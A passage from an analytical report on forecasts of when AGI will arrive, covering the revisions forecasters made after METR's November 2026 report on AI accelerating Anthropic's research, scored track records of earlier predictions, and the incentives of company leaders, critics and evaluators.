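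A panel's median comes from many people with different reasons, so nobody can confidently trace the gap to one premise. Doubts about whether AI will speed up its own development seem too small to explain it, since even without any help from AI, progress at the pre-2024 pace would reach very long software tasks in the early 2030s. A forecaster who arrives at 2050 has to expect either that progress will slow greatly before AGI or that it will leave out something AGI needs. The panel's target doesn't require Einstein-level ability, so the missing part would have to be more ordinary, such as learning on the job.

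A shortage of chips could also slow progress. Christiano told a Toronto audience that the current pace cannot last indefinitely, but that he saw no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years and thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). If he is right about the ten years, a chip shortage alone is unlikely to delay LEAP's less demanding target until 2050. Most of the gap between the forecasts would then come from the premise that human-level capability needs new ideas.

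Marcus and Hassabis share a premise and forecast the same event, but Marcus expects the missing parts to take longer. LeCun's position is harder to place because he rejects language models as a route to AGI but gives no date. He wants systems that learn to predict the physical world from video. If that approach worked quickly, AGI could arrive by 2030 even if he is right about language models.

The procedure also brings some apparent opponents closer together. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argues that AI will change society slowly, as earlier technologies did. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says this framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The AI Futures Project forecasts that discontinuity. The two sides disagree about how likely it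 is and how much it would change, since Narayanan doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### What changed in autumn 2026

METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Within two weeks, several forecasters had moved their dates.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Lifland wrote that his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given the same milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved by about a year. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up research five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They call METR's report the largest single influence on their new dates.

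Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives two reasons why such a finding should shorten a forecast. If AI already speeds up research more than he had thought, full automation is closer. If AI's contribution is also growing faster, companies will close the remaining gap faster. He calls this a strong update. He updated only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating without more chips, which depends on how strong each link in the feedback loop is.

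The AI Futures Project has changed its dates in both directions since 2025.

| When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The events of *AI 2027* | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| A later revision | AI that does AI research autonomously | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's median | End of 2028 |
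| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes the later revision, which also put superintelligence near 2034. The April 2026 row refers to an easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons for that change. Three concern METR's measurements of time horizons, including a faster estimate of how quickly they double. The fourth is that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

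If the horizon doubles every four months, cutting the required horizon to a third brings the date forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of his move came from a lower target and the rest from faster measured progress. A judgement like that can be reasonable, but outsiders can't check it the way they can check a trend.

The group's dates changed little in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began using engineers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, partly because nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to automate coding. They said this made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, the dates moved again by a year or more, which suggests that the confidence was premature.

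Patel's forecast moved to 2030 in the same period. The mathematician Olle Häggström gave no new date, but he was already shortening his timeline when he heard Christiano's interview, and he says in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that the interview contributed to the change.

These changes are much less independent than they might seem, because most of them rest on one report and the forecasters know each other's work. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, most of these forecasters will be wrong too.

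How much people changed their forecasts also depended on what they had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had believed Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5 times. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and thinks some people are now overreacting.

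Some forecasters did not shorten their timelines. Naam argued in November that AI companies' own data show much weaker performance on real work than the fast forecasts imply. Erdil still gives only a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years. Neither view requires METR to have made a mistake, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

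OpenAI provided another reason for caution two weeks after METR's report. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, on a measure similar to METR's main one. If AI were now the main driver of progress, one would expect a company with comparable models to speed up too. The difference may be because Anthropic uses its models better or started from a slower pace, or because one of the two measurements is wrong. The evidence does not support treating METR's figure as the speed of the whole industry.

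### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many people have also forecast nearer events. In October 2026 Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared such forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that someone who read a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

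| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average in every group | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
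| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054; Todd: 7% by the end of 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd was scoring his own predictions and had argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some stake in the result. But he reports his own worst misses, and most of the outcomes are public. He was right to expect most of the economy to carry on as normal. So far there have been no large effects on GDP or employment.

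Under Todd's rule for company leaders, Amodei's January 2026 forecast of one to two years would mean one to six years, or between 2027 and 2032. Hassabis's original forecast of 2030 falls within that range. However, Todd derived the rule from short-range claims, and nobody knows whether it works for larger ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion to Todd's in another 2026 report, which said that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. When an earlier set of LEAP results came out, Gizmodo contrasted the panel's slower view with the claims of technology leaders, who were closer to the actual outcomes on the near-term questions that Todd scored.

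If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that superforecasters had earlier given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. A single miss proves little, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. The page is also part of a campaign to get people to take early dates seriously, so the campaign had reason to choose this example. But the misses in Todd's table are in the same direction, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

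Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an older survey of AI experts and found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. The recent bias toward slow forecasts may therefore reflect a change of pace around 2024 that most people missed. If progress slowed again, forecasters who had learned to expect faster progress would predict milestones too early.

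*AI 2027* has a mixed record. Apolo, a technology vendor, reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026 and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they put the figure at 70–90%. Todd cites this range in calling the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. An event that *AI 2027* predicted for April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen in May 2028 at 65% of the pace, or between the summer of 2027 and early 2028 at 70–90%.

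The result depends on what one measures. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. But by Naam's measure of real research tasks, the scenario was far too optimistic. Its writers also graded it themselves, though their result of 65% doesn't suggest they were generous.

### What benchmark success says about AGI

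A correct forecast of FrontierMath shows a good understanding of progress on checkable work, but a date for AGI also depends on everything else.

AI's surprising progress in mathematics could mean that all of AI is moving faster than people thought, in which case forecasts for AGI should move earlier. It could also mean that mathematics was easier for AI than people thought, in which case the date of the last capability needed for AGI need not change. The December 2024 survey suggests that researchers were badly wrong about the order in which AI would gain capabilities. They expected AI to do every task better than people by 2042, but not to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until 12 years later.

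Bayes' rule shows roughly how far such evidence should move a forecast. Suppose rapid gains on benchmarks were 90% likely if AGI arrives by 2030, and 60% likely if it does not. Seeing those gains would raise the odds that AGI arrives by 2030 by a factor of 1.5. A forecaster at 50% should move to 60%, and one at 10% should move to about 14%. The 60% likelihood of rapid gains without AGI by 2030 is invented, but it can't be very low, because people who expect AGI much later can also accept that AI improves fast at checkable work.

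The mathematical results are somewhat stronger evidence than the benchmark scores. Todd found a smaller gap than he had expected between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights. In at least one field, then, progress on a benchmark carried over to open questions, though their answers could still be checked. The equivalent evidence for continual learning would be an AI worker that improves over several months in an ordinary job.

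Slow economic change is only weak evidence against early AGI. Alexander gives only a 25% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them. If he is right, the labour market could look fairly normal for some time after a system meets his definition of AGI.

### Incentives

A belief that AGI is close helps company leaders raise money, recruit researchers and justify data centres. ETV Bharat notes that METR studied Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's call to slow the industry down is harder to explain this way, since regulation could cost Anthropic money, though it could burden smaller rivals more. Anthropic's statement that it may soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration deserves more weight than a remark on stage, because it appeared in a stock market filing, and companies can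 be sued for misleading investors in one.

Marcus quotes Hassabis objecting to the use of AGI as a marketing term "for commercial gain". Google has a large advertising income and depends less on investors' enthusiasm than OpenAI or Anthropic does, which gave Hassabis more freedom to be cautious in January. It was also convenient for him to say that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI while rivals were hinting that they had almost built it. He says he has since made some of his language urgent to prompt governments to act.

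Critics have interests of their own. LeCun left Meta to found a company developing an alternative to language models, and the company will find investors more easily if they believe language models are a dead end. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on contradicting AI companies. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd, and Schmidt turned out to be right.

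People who warn about AI may also prefer early dates, because a danger next year attracts more attention than one in 2045. Lifland and colleagues combined their November forecast with a call for a pause. But the group had previously moved its dates later, which made its best-known work look less urgent. Forecasts that go against the forecaster's interests deserve slightly more weight. Erdil, for example, works for Google DeepMind but gives a much later date than its chairman does.

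METR depends on AI companies for access. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the study's co-authors during the study, and that the co-author declined. METR has since tightened its rules to require staff in that position to withdraw from the work, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at the companies. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but this is difficult while those organisations own the most informative data.

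So far, forecasters' incentives have been a poor guide to the size of their errors. On the questions Todd scored, the people with the most to gain from excitement were only slightly too optimistic, and superforecasters, who had little to gain from either answer, did worse. Claims about AGI itself may turn out differently. The first test comes in January 2028, the deadline for Amodei's January 2025 forecast of AI better than almost all humans.
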